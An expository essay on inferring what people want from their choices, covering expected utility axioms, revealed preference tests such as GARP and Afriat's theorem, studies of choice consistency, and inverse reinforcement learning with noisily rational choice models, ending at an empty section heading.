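# Treating people as coherent agents: inferring what they want and what is good for them from their choices

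## Preferences, utility functions and coherent choice

People often infer what someone wants from what that person does. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) give the example of Franz, who leaves his office and goes to Starbucks for a cappuccino. A friend who sees him go can explain the trip by supposing that Franz wanted coffee and believed Starbucks had some and the office had none. The explanation needs both suppositions, because if the friend knew that Franz had just filled the office coffee machine, the same trip would suggest a different goal, perhaps fresh air.

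Economists, philosophers and AI researchers formally model a person as an agent who consistently maximises a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent the person's preferences. They infer this function from the person's choices, and then often treat it as what the person wants or what is good for them. Welfare economics, which judges taxes, markets and public projects by how well people's lives go, relies on this method. So does value learning, the part of AI research in which a system infers what people want instead of starting with a fixed objective.

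### Ranking outcomes

The model starts from a preference relation, which compares options two at a time. Write A ≽ B for "the person ranks A at least as high as B". The person strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them if both hold. Two axioms constrain the relation:

- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

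Completeness requires a person to either rank any two options or call them equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring cappuccino to tea, tea to juice and juice to cappuccino.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, a preference relation is complete and transitive if and only if some function u gives A at least as high a number as B exactly when A ≽ B. This is because such a relation ranks all the options, possibly with ties, and any numbers that are higher for preferred options and equal for tied ones will represent that ranking. A function of this kind is called an ordinal utility function. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1000, 2 and −5 represent a ranking of three drinks just as well as 3, 2 and 1.

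That freedom makes ordinal numbers useless for comparing gambles. Suppose one gamble gives equal chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives equal chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, which favours the second.

How much the axioms rule out also depends on how finely one describes the options. An analyst can remove the cycle of drinks by treating "cappuccino when the alternative is tea" and "cappuccino when the alternative is juice" as different outcomes. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports the worry that an analyst can always do this, in which case transitivity rules out nothing. The philosopher John Broome would allow the distinction only where it is not irrational to prefer one outcome to the other. Philip Pettit,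 another philosopher, would allow it only where the outcomes differ in some quality the person cares about. Both rules require a judgement that the record of choices does not supply, so any claim that someone's preferences obey the axioms depends on first deciding what the options are.

### Risk and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery, in decision theory, is an option that yields various outcomes with known probabilities. Franz faces one if Starbucks sometimes closes early. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences over lotteries must be like for that person to count as maximising expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

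EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

They needed completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, and two further axioms:

- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then for any C and any p, the person ranks a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise at least as high as one giving B with probability p and C otherwise.

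Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that a person would refuse even the smallest chance of it for a modest gain. Many people think they would not accept any chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the very small chance of being killed by a car.

The independence axiom requires a preference between two lotteries to depend only on where they differ. If Franz prefers cappuccino to tea, he should like a coin toss for cappuccino or nothing at least as much as a coin toss for tea or nothing. People violate this axiom in some of the best-known experiments on choice, even though it looks compelling in the abstract.

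The theorem concerns a person's preferences over all the lotteries that can be built from a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility. Such preferences are called coherent; where there is no risk, completeness and transitivity are enough. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, the two ways in which Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. For any positive a and any b, a·u + b represents the same preferences, and no other function does so through expected utility.

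A worked case shows how choices fix the numbers. Let A be a cappuccino, B a cup of tea from the office kitchen and C no hot drink at all, in Franz's order of preference. The tea is there for certain. If he sets out for Starbucks, he gets the cappuccino if the shop is open and nothing if it is shut, because his colleagues will have finished the tea. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Suppose that Franz goes when the chance of finding the shop open is 80%, stays when it is 60%, and is indifferent at 70%. Then B for certain is as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, and

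u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

If we had assigned the cappuccino 5 and no drink 1, the tea's utility would have been 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. On both scales, the tea is 70% of the way from the worst outcome to the best.

The 0.7 reflects Franz's attitude to risk as well as his liking for tea. A cautious person who finds tea merely acceptable could have the same switching point as a bold person who loves it. The number also can't be used to compare how strongly different people feel about the drinks. Franz and his friend might agree on every lottery over the three drinks, even if the drinks range from mildly annoying to mildly pleasant for one of them and from miserable to delightful for the other. Welfare economists who want to weigh one person's gain against another's loss must therefore add assumptions to those of the theorem.

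The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, and the friend watching Franz does not know what chance he assigned to finding the shop open. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a longer list of axioms allows an observer to derive both a probability function and a utility function from preferences alone. The idea is that someone who would rather win a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads more likely. However, the derivation requires the agent to have a very large set of preferences. Thoma notes that Savage's agent must rank even an act that brings great happiness if the apocalypse happens tomorrow.

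### What the utility function stands for

This mathematics is compatible with two interpretations of a utility function. In the first, people choose as if they maximised utility, and the function summarises the pattern in their choices. In the second, people have goals in their minds that cause their choices, and the function measures those goals, for example as strengths of desire.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical form of the as-if reading in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They held that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List answer that the evidence for a theory is distinct from its content. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and pans as evidence for theories about how people lived. This seems right, and it allows for theories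 about mental states, but it does not establish that the particular numbers derived from a representation theorem correspond to anything in a person's head.

Thoma (2020) takes an intermediate position in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. (A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person because they chose one option when another was available.) Thoma concedes that an economist needs some access to a person's mind to describe the options they are choosing between. To say what Franz chose, for example, one has to know that he thought the office had no coffee. But the preference itself, on this view, can still be a pattern in behaviour. *Reply to Hausman* (Thoma 2024) adds that the mental states behind a choice are often coarser and more partial than the preferences in the model. A shopper may evaluate particular aspects of what they buy without evaluating the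 full basket.

The meaning of the axioms depends on what we take preferences to be. If preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose, the completeness axiom is almost automatically true, because a person who has to choose will end up taking something. Completeness is much harder to believe if preferences are judgements about which option is better, because the person must then have such a judgement, or a settled indifference, for every pair of options.

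How we interpret the utility function also affects what can count as a mistake. On the as-if reading, someone whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to fall short of. On the mental reading, the function measures real desires, so a person can have definite goals and still make choices that serve those goals badly. To say that people sometimes fail to get what they want because they lack attention or skill, we need something like the mental reading, and then we have to explain how an observer could find out what their goals are.

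### Choices over time

Much behaviour consists of connected actions, which AI researchers describe in slightly different terms. A policy is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes in each situation. A reward function, machine learning's counterpart to a utility function, assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent's goal is to maximise the total over time.

Suppose a cappuccino is worth +10 to Franz and each minute of walking −1. An eight-minute round trip earns 2, against 0 for staying at his desk, so he goes. A twelve-minute round trip earns −2, so he stays. His best policy is to go whenever the trip takes less than ten minutes. If he makes the eight-minute trip and declines the twelve-minute one, an observer who assumes that he follows his best policy can infer that a cappuccino is worth between eight and twelve minutes of walking to him.

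Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that several leading methods of value learning assume a person's behaviour approximately maximises a sum of rewards over time, and then search for a reward function that explains it. "Approximately" usually means that the person picks better options more often than worse ones. A reward that depends only on the present situation and action cannot express preferences about how events at different times relate, unless the description of the situation includes the relevant history. If Franz likes to vary his drinks over the week, for example, the description has to include what he drank on earlier days.

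### The argument in four premises

Thoma lists what an observer needs in order to get from someone's choices to their desires. The choices must mostly reflect the person's preferences, the preferences must mostly obey the axioms, and the utilities in the representation must correspond to what the person actually desires. Welfare economics and value learning add a further step, from what people want to what one ought to do for them. Put together, the reasoning is this:

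1. A person's choices come from coherent preferences, at least roughly.
2. An observer can recover those preferences from the choices.
3. What the observer recovers is what the person really wants.
4. Satisfying it is good for the person, or is what an assistant should aim at.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports less of this than its prominence suggests. It shows what follows if someone's preferences obey the axioms, but not whether anyone's do. Some philosophers argue that people at least ought to obey them, since a trader could exploit a person with cyclic preferences, but people may not do as they ought. The theorem does not establish premise 3 either. It shows that one can represent a coherent person as an expected utility maximiser, but it doesn't rule out other representations of the same person or give any reason to think that this one captures their desires.

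Premise 4 has two versions, one from welfare economics and one about assistants, and one can hold without the other. The first concerns welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. If Franz fetches the cappuccino for a sick colleague and misses his own lunch, he gets what he prefers, but it is not obvious that he is better off. He may also want a drink without knowing that it will make him ill. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that only informed preferences count towards welfare, and replies to the main criticisms of this view in recent economics and philosophy of science. The assistant version does not need a theory of welfare. An assistant might bring Franz what he wants out of respect for his choice, with no view on whether coffee is good for him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and reject a common form of this version, which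 holds that an AI system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.

In practice, people who rely on one of these premises tend to rely on the others. Gul and Pesendorfer are sceptical of most normative economics, but they accept a minimal test of institutions, which asks whether some change would give at least one person an outcome higher in their revealed preferences and nobody a lower one. Designers of recommender systems often show each user the items that user is most likely to engage with, presuming that the user finds those items most rewarding. Designers who also treat a high click rate as proof that the system serves its users well are relying on all four premises.

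## Recovering preferences from consistent choices

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts with a person's preferences and derives utilities from them. An economist usually has less information, perhaps a list of what someone bought and at what prices. Revealed preference theory is the study of what economists can infer about the buyer's preferences from such a list.

The economist Paul Samuelson began this line of research in 1938 to eliminate utility from the theory of demand, at a time when economists widely thought utility unmeasurable (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*). He replaced it with a condition on purchases, now called the weak axiom. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they never buy the second when they could have afforded the first. This condition yielded some but not all of what utility theory implied about demand.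 Hendrik Houthakker supplied the rest in 1950 with the strong axiom, which extends the condition from pairs of bundles to longer cycles. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. As Beck remarks, research meant to remove utility from economics thus produced tools for deriving it from choices.

### Direct and indirect revealed preference

Suppose an observer records several purchases. In purchase t the prices are pᵗ and the shopper takes the bundle xᵗ. Write pᵗ·y for the cost of a bundle y at those prices. The standard definitions, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) set out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, are these:

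- xᵗ is directly revealed preferred to y if y would have cost no more: pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·y.
- The preference is strict if y would have cost less: pᵗ·xᵗ > pᵗ·y.
- xᵗ is indirectly revealed preferred to y if a chain of direct comparisons leads from one to the other, as when xᵗ is revealed preferred to z and z to y.

Inferring a strict preference requires assuming that people like having more. A shopper who passed over a cheaper bundle could have bought it and spent the change on a little extra. The bundle they chose must be at least as good as the cheaper one with the extra, so it must be better than the cheaper one alone.

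The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids these comparisons from going round in a circle. If x is revealed preferred to y, directly or indirectly, then y must not be strictly and directly revealed preferred to x. The strong axiom also rules out ties between different bundles.

A shopper buys only rice and beans, and (2, 4) means two kilos of rice and four of beans. On one day rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2. On another day the prices are reversed.

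| Prices (rice, beans) | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 |

If the shopper buys (2, 4) on the first day and (4, 2) on the second, they spend 10 each time and could have had the other bundle for 8. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP. No utility function that increases with the amount of food can explain both purchases, since each bundle would need a higher utility than the other.

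With the purchases swapped, the shopper takes (4, 2) on the first day for 8, when (2, 4) would have cost 10, and (2, 4) on the second day for 8, when (4, 2) would have cost 10. If 8 was all they had to spend, they could not have afforded the other bundle on either day. There is no violation, but there is also no evidence about which bundle they like better.

### Afriat's theorem

Afriat proved that, for any finite list of purchases, three statements are equivalent:

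1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one of each for every purchase, such that for all purchases s and t

   uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

3. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function gives each purchase at least as high a number as anything else the shopper could have bought for the same money.

Here uᵗ is the utility of purchase t, and λᵗ is roughly how much a little more money would have added to it. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) explains the inequalities as fitting the data to the conditions for an optimum. At a shopper's best affordable bundle, the last unit of money brings the same gain whichever good they spend it on, so the utility gained from a little more of each good is proportional to its price. A concave function, one with no increasing returns, never rises above the straight line that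 touches it at a point. Each inequality applies this condition to a pair of purchases.

For the inconsistent shopper, the two inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. After the swap they become u₂ ≤ u₁ + 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂, and solutions are easy to find. A computer can look for them by linear programming even when the list is long. Any solution then yields a utility function:

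U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ).

When both λs are 1, this function ranks the consistent shopper's two bundles equally if u₁ = u₂ = 0, puts (2, 4) above (4, 2) if u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, and does the reverse if u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. All three functions fit both purchases perfectly.

So Afriat's theorem guarantees a utility function that fits the purchases, but usually a great many others fit too, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out. The result for lotteries was much stronger, leaving only the scale and zero point free, because it assumed preferences over every possible lottery, whereas a shopper leaves only a finite list of purchases. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) shows exactly which rankings of purchased bundles all the fitting functions share. If one bundle is revealed preferred to another, directly or indirectly, every fitting function ranks it at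 least as high. Otherwise, some fitting function ranks it lower.

The theorem also depends on its assumption that people want more. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, any purchases would fit a shopper who is indifferent between everything. Assuming concavity, by contrast, rules out no additional purchases, because if any function on which more is better fits the purchases, a concave one does too. A finite list of purchases at fixed prices therefore cannot show that a shopper's tastes are not concave.

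Economists who want to predict behaviour at new prices need a single utility function. In a passage Beck quotes, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe the usual procedure. Economists choose a family of utility functions with a few adjustable parameters, estimate the parameters from observed choices, and use the result to infer unobserved ones. When a person's purchases don't show which of two options they prefer, the economist's choice of family determines the ranking.

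### How consistent people are

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so it does not distinguish a shopper who wastes a penny from one who buys at random. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index between 0 and 1. It is the largest number e for which the violations disappear when a purchase counts as revealed preferred only to bundles that would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent.

For the inconsistent shopper the index is 0.8. At any higher value of e, each bundle still comes out strictly better than the other, because 8 is less than e × 10. At 0.8 the comparisons become ties, and the choices fit the function that takes the smaller of (rice + 2 × beans) and (2 × rice + beans), which equals 8 for both bundles. By that measure, the shopper spent 10 each day on something no better than 8 would have bought, wasting a fifth of the money. *Revealed Rationality* notes that the index can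 equal 1 even though GARP fails. This happens when a violation depends on two bundles costing exactly the same, since the slightest cut in the budget removes the comparison.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency*, measured the index for the same people in a shop and in an experiment. They selected 6,144 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months, and 1,055 of them took part in the experiment. Each participant divided 100 tokens between two accounts 22 times. The cash value of a token differed between the accounts and changed from one decision to the next, and each account had an even chance of being the one that paid out. For the shop data, the researchers treated each month as one choice of how much meat and how many vegetables to buy at that customer's average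 prices.

| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 22 | 24 |
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Simulated random choosers scoring above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |

Most people violated GARP at least once, but on average a budget cut of between 5% and 6% was enough to remove the violations. The simulated choosers in the last row matter because purchase data can be too weak to reveal inconsistent choices. If a shopper's budget grows every month and prices hardly change, almost any purchases will satisfy GARP. Here the random choosers did much worse than the real ones, so the test had some power to detect inconsistency.

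The correlation between people's scores in the two settings was close to zero, and it stayed there when Chen and colleagues measured violations in three other ways. A second experiment, with 302 other customers, suggests that the setting matters more than the kind of decision. Participants divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their scores on the three tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41 (1 would mean that the tasks ranked people identically). Within the supermarket, the correlations were weaker, from about −0.05 to 0.17 across types of food and from 0.11 to 0.19 across periods.

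The supermarket average of 0.946 is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers shuffled each person's spending shares among that person's own budgets thousands of times, which broke any link between what the person bought and that month's prices. They counted someone as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions scored higher than the real one. In the experiment 77% of people passed, but in the supermarket only 23% did. For most shoppers, then, the test could not distinguish their actual responses to prices from a random arrangement of the same spending shares.

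Some of this may be due to how things were measured. Lumping all meat together at an average price is crude, and Chen and colleagues think errors in reconstructing people's budgets may partly explain the lack of correlation. Shoppers' tastes also appeared to differ between spring and the colder seasons, and someone whose tastes vary over the year can look inconsistent without making any mistake.

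People can get a high score, however, without weighing up the options. In the second experiment, about a quarter of participants tended to choose near the middle of the range when the two prices were similar. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Geoffroy de Clippel and others on people whose choices fit a utility function but who were often following simple rules that happen to produce such choices. The evidence therefore gives only qualified support to the argument's first premise, that choices come from roughly coherent preferences. Most people's choices in these settings were close to some utility function, but we can't take a good score in one setting as a sign that someone will be consistent in another. Experiments designed to provoke conflicting choices challenge the premise more strongly.

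### From preferred to better off

Welfare economists use revealed preference to judge policies. Suppose the consistent shopper has been buying the bundle (4, 2) at prices (1, 2), spending 8. A reform changes the prices to (2, 1) and raises the shopper's budget to 10. The old bundle now costs 10, so the shopper can still afford it. If they buy something else, the new bundle is revealed preferred to the old one, and the economist concludes that the reform has made the shopper better off. This conclusion holds for every utility function that fits the shopper's purchases.

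If the budget stays at 8 instead, the shopper can no longer afford (4, 2) and buys (2, 4). Their purchases then don't show whether the reform helped. Of the three functions constructed above, one implies no change, one a gain and one a loss.

Both cases assume that what a person prefers more is better for them. The economists Dalton and Ghosal describe this as the standard assumption of normative economics, which treats the preferences revealed in choices as identical to those that represent a person's best interests. The theory of choice does not imply this assumption. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, point out that a person who always picks whatever causes them the most pain is rational in the sense of the model. An economist who applied the welfare test to this person's choices would recommend giving them access to more painful options.

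### What the chooser believed

Everyone sometimes acts on a false belief, so to infer a preference from a choice, we have to know what the person thought they were choosing. Someone who drinks poison thinking it is water does not prefer poison to staying alive. Beck borrows a milder case from Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste after mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would predict Sam's later food choices badly.

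Choices sometimes give clues about beliefs too. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* (2008) considers a person who bets on tails after a coin has landed heads six times. It is more plausible that they think tails is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy, than that they have a taste for betting on changes. Now suppose that after six heads they choose to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that they reverse this after six tails. If they believe in the fallacy, they are attaching blueberries to whichever side they think more likely, so they must like blueberries better, and we don't need to assume they have a strange preference about coins.

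That inference needs an assumption about how people form beliefs, and the bets alone do not prove that assumption. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) conclude that no welfare analysis can rest on choice alone. But they are optimistic that choices, combined with such assumptions, can reveal both what people want and how they fail to get it.

Thoma replies that beliefs need to enter only when we describe the options. This preserves the definition of preference but makes preferences harder to infer from observed choices. If two customers take a spoonful from the same bowl and only one of them knows it is wasabi, they have made different choices, but nobody could tell this by watching them.

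### What the menu tells the chooser

What an option means can depend on which other options are available. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a distant acquaintance invites someone in for tea. The guest chooses tea over going home, but goes home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. The first choice reveals a preference for tea over leaving, and the second a preference for leaving over tea, so together they violate the weak axiom. But the guest hasn't made a mistake, because they learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

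Manners can have the same effect without any new information. A polite diner takes an apple from a bowl of two but leaves the last one for somebody else. If diners care only about the fruit, adding a second apple shouldn't change whether they prefer an apple to nothing.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. An economist can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple from a bowl of two" as different options, but needs to know about manners to separate them. The cycle of drinks raised the same problem of how to describe options. GARP can still be useful, since it is often reasonable to treat rice from a supermarket as the same good in every purchase. But a failed test could mean either that the shopper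 is inconsistent or that a purchase was badly described.

### Whether preferences are only patterns of choice

The philosopher Daniel Hausman sees these difficulties as a reason to stop defining preference by choice. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) calls the notion of revealed preference unclear and argues that its defenders wrongly infer that economic theories must avoid mentioning unobservable mental states because they should be testable. The problem is especially clear in games. To work out what a player will do, a theorist needs the player's preferences over outcomes, including outcomes that depend on someone else's move, which the player never chooses between directly. Voters likewise care who wins but choose only how to vote.

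Many economists have endorsed the view that Hausman criticizes. *Revealed-Preference Theory* (Hausman 2012) quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's statement that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Beck adds the objection that preferences could then not explain choices. If Franz's preference for coffee just is his choosing coffee, we learn nothing from hearing that he chose it because he preferred it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that explanations need not cite causes, and that an economist can explain a purchase by fitting it into a pattern that covers many other purchases.

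A more modest defence keeps to the as-if reading, on which economists need only a useful representation of people's choices. According to Thoma, leaving people's minds out of it lets economists keep their subject separate from psychology, avoid relying on doubtful psychological theories, and apply the same model to people who decide in very different ways. Beck replies that economists can keep these benefits and still treat preferences as mental states, provided they identify those states by what they do rather than what they are made of. That seems right, and it removes much of the reason for insisting that preferences are nothing but choices.

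Treating a utility function only as a summary of choices works best when the aim is prediction. A function fitted to last year's purchases is adequate for that aim if it correctly forecasts how much less rice people will buy after a tax, even if no shopper has ever thought in those terms. Claiming that the tax is bad for them requires more support, because a summary of someone's purchases is not by itself a reason to give them more of what it ranks highly. The usual reasons are that people mostly know what they are buying and mostly buy what matters to them, which are claims about their beliefs and motives.

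## Inferring rewards from behaviour that is roughly rational

Revealed preference theory works best on separate purchases by a shopper who makes no mistakes. A driver crossing a city, by contrast, makes dozens of turns, each of which changes the later choices, and sometimes takes a worse road for no visible reason. To infer what such a person wants, AI researchers use inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward function and a machine learns by trial and error how to get a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour.

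Some reward functions are easy to write down. In chess, a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. There is no equally obvious formula for scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on training robots. One way to get a formula is to infer it from the behaviour of people who already do the task well.

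### From recorded actions to a reward function

The method has five steps:

1. Describe the setting: the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them in each, and where each action leads.
2. Record what the person does.
3. Choose a model of the chooser, which gives the probability of each action for any reward function the person might have.
4. Search for a reward function that makes the recorded actions likely.
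5. Plan with that reward function, either to predict the person's behaviour somewhere new or to direct a machine that acts for them.

Suppose Franz can walk to Starbucks along the street in four minutes or through the park in five. Each minute counts as −1, and walking through the park adds some unknown amount w. The coffee is the same either way, so the street is worth −4 and the park −5 + w. If Franz nearly always goes through the park, w is probably more than 1. An observer who estimates that w = 2 can use that estimate to plan routes for Franz. If a closed gate adds three minutes to the park route, the value of that route falls to −6, and Franz should switch to the street.

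In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described all the reward functions that would make it optimal. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng published *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which treats an expert, such as a good driver, as maximising a weighted sum of known features. Real drivers do not always choose optimally, and researchers soon replaced the perfect chooser in step 3 with one who only tends to pick better options.

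### The noisily rational formula

In the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / [sum over all available options b of exp(β·V(b))]

When choices unfold over time, V(a) includes the rewards the person can expect later as well as the immediate one. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks better options. With only two options, the formula depends on the gap between their values:

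P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

With a gap of 1, the person takes the better option half the time at β = 0, 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and over 99% at β = 5. A wider gap has the same effect as a higher β, so under this model the person makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used a formula of this kind to turn observed actions into a probability distribution over reward functions. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the recorded actions under that function, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Franz likes the park (w = 2) or doesn't care about it (w = 0). The park is better by 1 in the first case and worse by 1 in the second. Franz then takes the park on three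 days out of four. If β = 1, the probability that he likes the park rises from 50% to 88%. If β = 2, the observer takes Franz to be more reliable, so each walk is stronger evidence and the same four walks raise the probability to 98%.

The observer cannot infer β from the choice shares either. If Franz takes the park on 73% of days, the formula implies that β × gap is about 1. The gap could be 1 with β = 1, meaning that Franz has a mild preference and follows it carefully, or 10 with β = 0.1, meaning that he has a strong preference and follows it carelessly.

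Varying the options helps, provided the observer fixes a unit. Suppose roadworks add a minute to the park route and Franz then splits his trips evenly between the two routes. The extra minute has cancelled the park's advantage, so if a minute of walking counts as 1, the gap was 1 and β must be 1. But this only measures Franz's liking for the park relative to his dislike of walking, so the observer still can't compare it with his friend's liking for the park.

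Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several justifications for the exponential form. One goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. Another is an argument from caution, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues brought to this field in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Many policies would match a few known facts about Franz, such as his average walking time and his share of park trips. The exponential formula gives the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most random one that fits those facts, so it adds no further pattern. A third justification is that working out which option is best takes effort, and people stop before they are sure.

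None of these arguments shows that people choose this way, and Luce's condition can lead to implausible predictions. Suppose Franz divides his trips equally between the street and a path through the park, and the city then opens a second park path that he finds no different from the first. Under the formula, he would now take each of the three routes a third of the time. It seems more likely that he would still take the street half the time.

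### Mistakes or reasons the observer cannot see

Economists reached the same formula through dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who choose repeatedly from a short list of options while thinking ahead. Rawat and Rust, whose survey compares the two fields, trace the economic version to work by Daniel McFadden in the 1970s and by Rust in the 1980s. In that work, people always take the best option, but they know things about their options that the observer does not.

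On a given day, the park is worth V(park) + ε(park) to Franz, and the street is worth V(street) + ε(street). The observer can estimate the V terms. The ε terms, which economists call shocks, cover everything else, such as rain, new shoes or a colleague he would like to avoid. Franz knows both shocks before he sets out and picks the higher total. Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the type 1 extreme value distribution, with a spread σ. The difference between two such shocks follows another standard curve, the logistic, and the probability that Franz takes the option with the higher V comes out as

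1 / (1 + exp(−gap/σ)).

This is the noisily rational formula with β = 1/σ. A low β now means that factors the observer cannot see strongly affect Franz's choices, and it is no evidence of poor judgement. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists assume this distribution largely because it keeps the calculations manageable. The usual assumption that shocks are independent from one period to the next is also restrictive, since a sprained ankle can affect Franz's walks for weeks.

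The two readings can lead to opposite advice. Suppose the park is worth 1 to Franz on average and the street 0, and β = 1, so he takes the street on 27% of days. If those days are mistakes, his average result is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 = 0.73. Closing the street would raise it to 1. If he has good reasons on those days, economists calculate the average value of having both routes as

(1/β) × log[exp(β·V(park)) + exp(β·V(street))] = log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31.

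Closing the street would now lower his welfare from 1.31 to 1. An observer with an unlimited record of Franz's walks would see the same 73% in both cases, and would need other evidence to learn why he sometimes takes the street.

The truth for most people is presumably a mixture. AI researchers have often avoided the question by adding a bonus for entropy to the person's goals, which treats the person as liking randomness. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. They prefer an explanation by the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, who derive the formula for a person who must spend effort to learn which option is better. That explanation covers a single choice, and extending it to a sequence of choices would require a model of how the person's beliefs change.

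### Taxing cars in Denmark

In 2019, Denmark's registration tax could reach 150% for most new cars. The tax has changed little, so economists can't predict the effects of a lower one just by looking at the past. In *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish households want from their cars, using nearly 39 million observations of households keeping, replacing or giving up a car from one period to the next. They then simulated the market under other taxes.

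In their simulations, a lower registration tax combined with a higher fuel tax increases aggregate welfare, tax revenue and car ownership. It also makes the cars on the road newer and reduces driving and carbon dioxide emissions. The prediction about emissions depends on the details of the model and the reform. A 2019 version of the work, *Equilibrium trade in automobile markets*, set the model's parameters to match the Danish economy and simulated a reform that left total revenue unchanged. Emissions then rose substantially, because more people owned cars and the cars were bigger.

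The welfare gain depends on the economists' interpretation of noise. The 2019 paper describes the shocks as real differences in what it costs people to maintain a car, find another one and complete a sale. These differences are one reason people gain from trading used cars. If some sales in the data were mistakes, the model would count them as gains too.

Experiments can test whether such a model predicts behaviour correctly. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and used it to predict how the treatment group would respond. The predictions were accurate, but such a test does not show whether the model is right about welfare.

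### Routes in Google Maps

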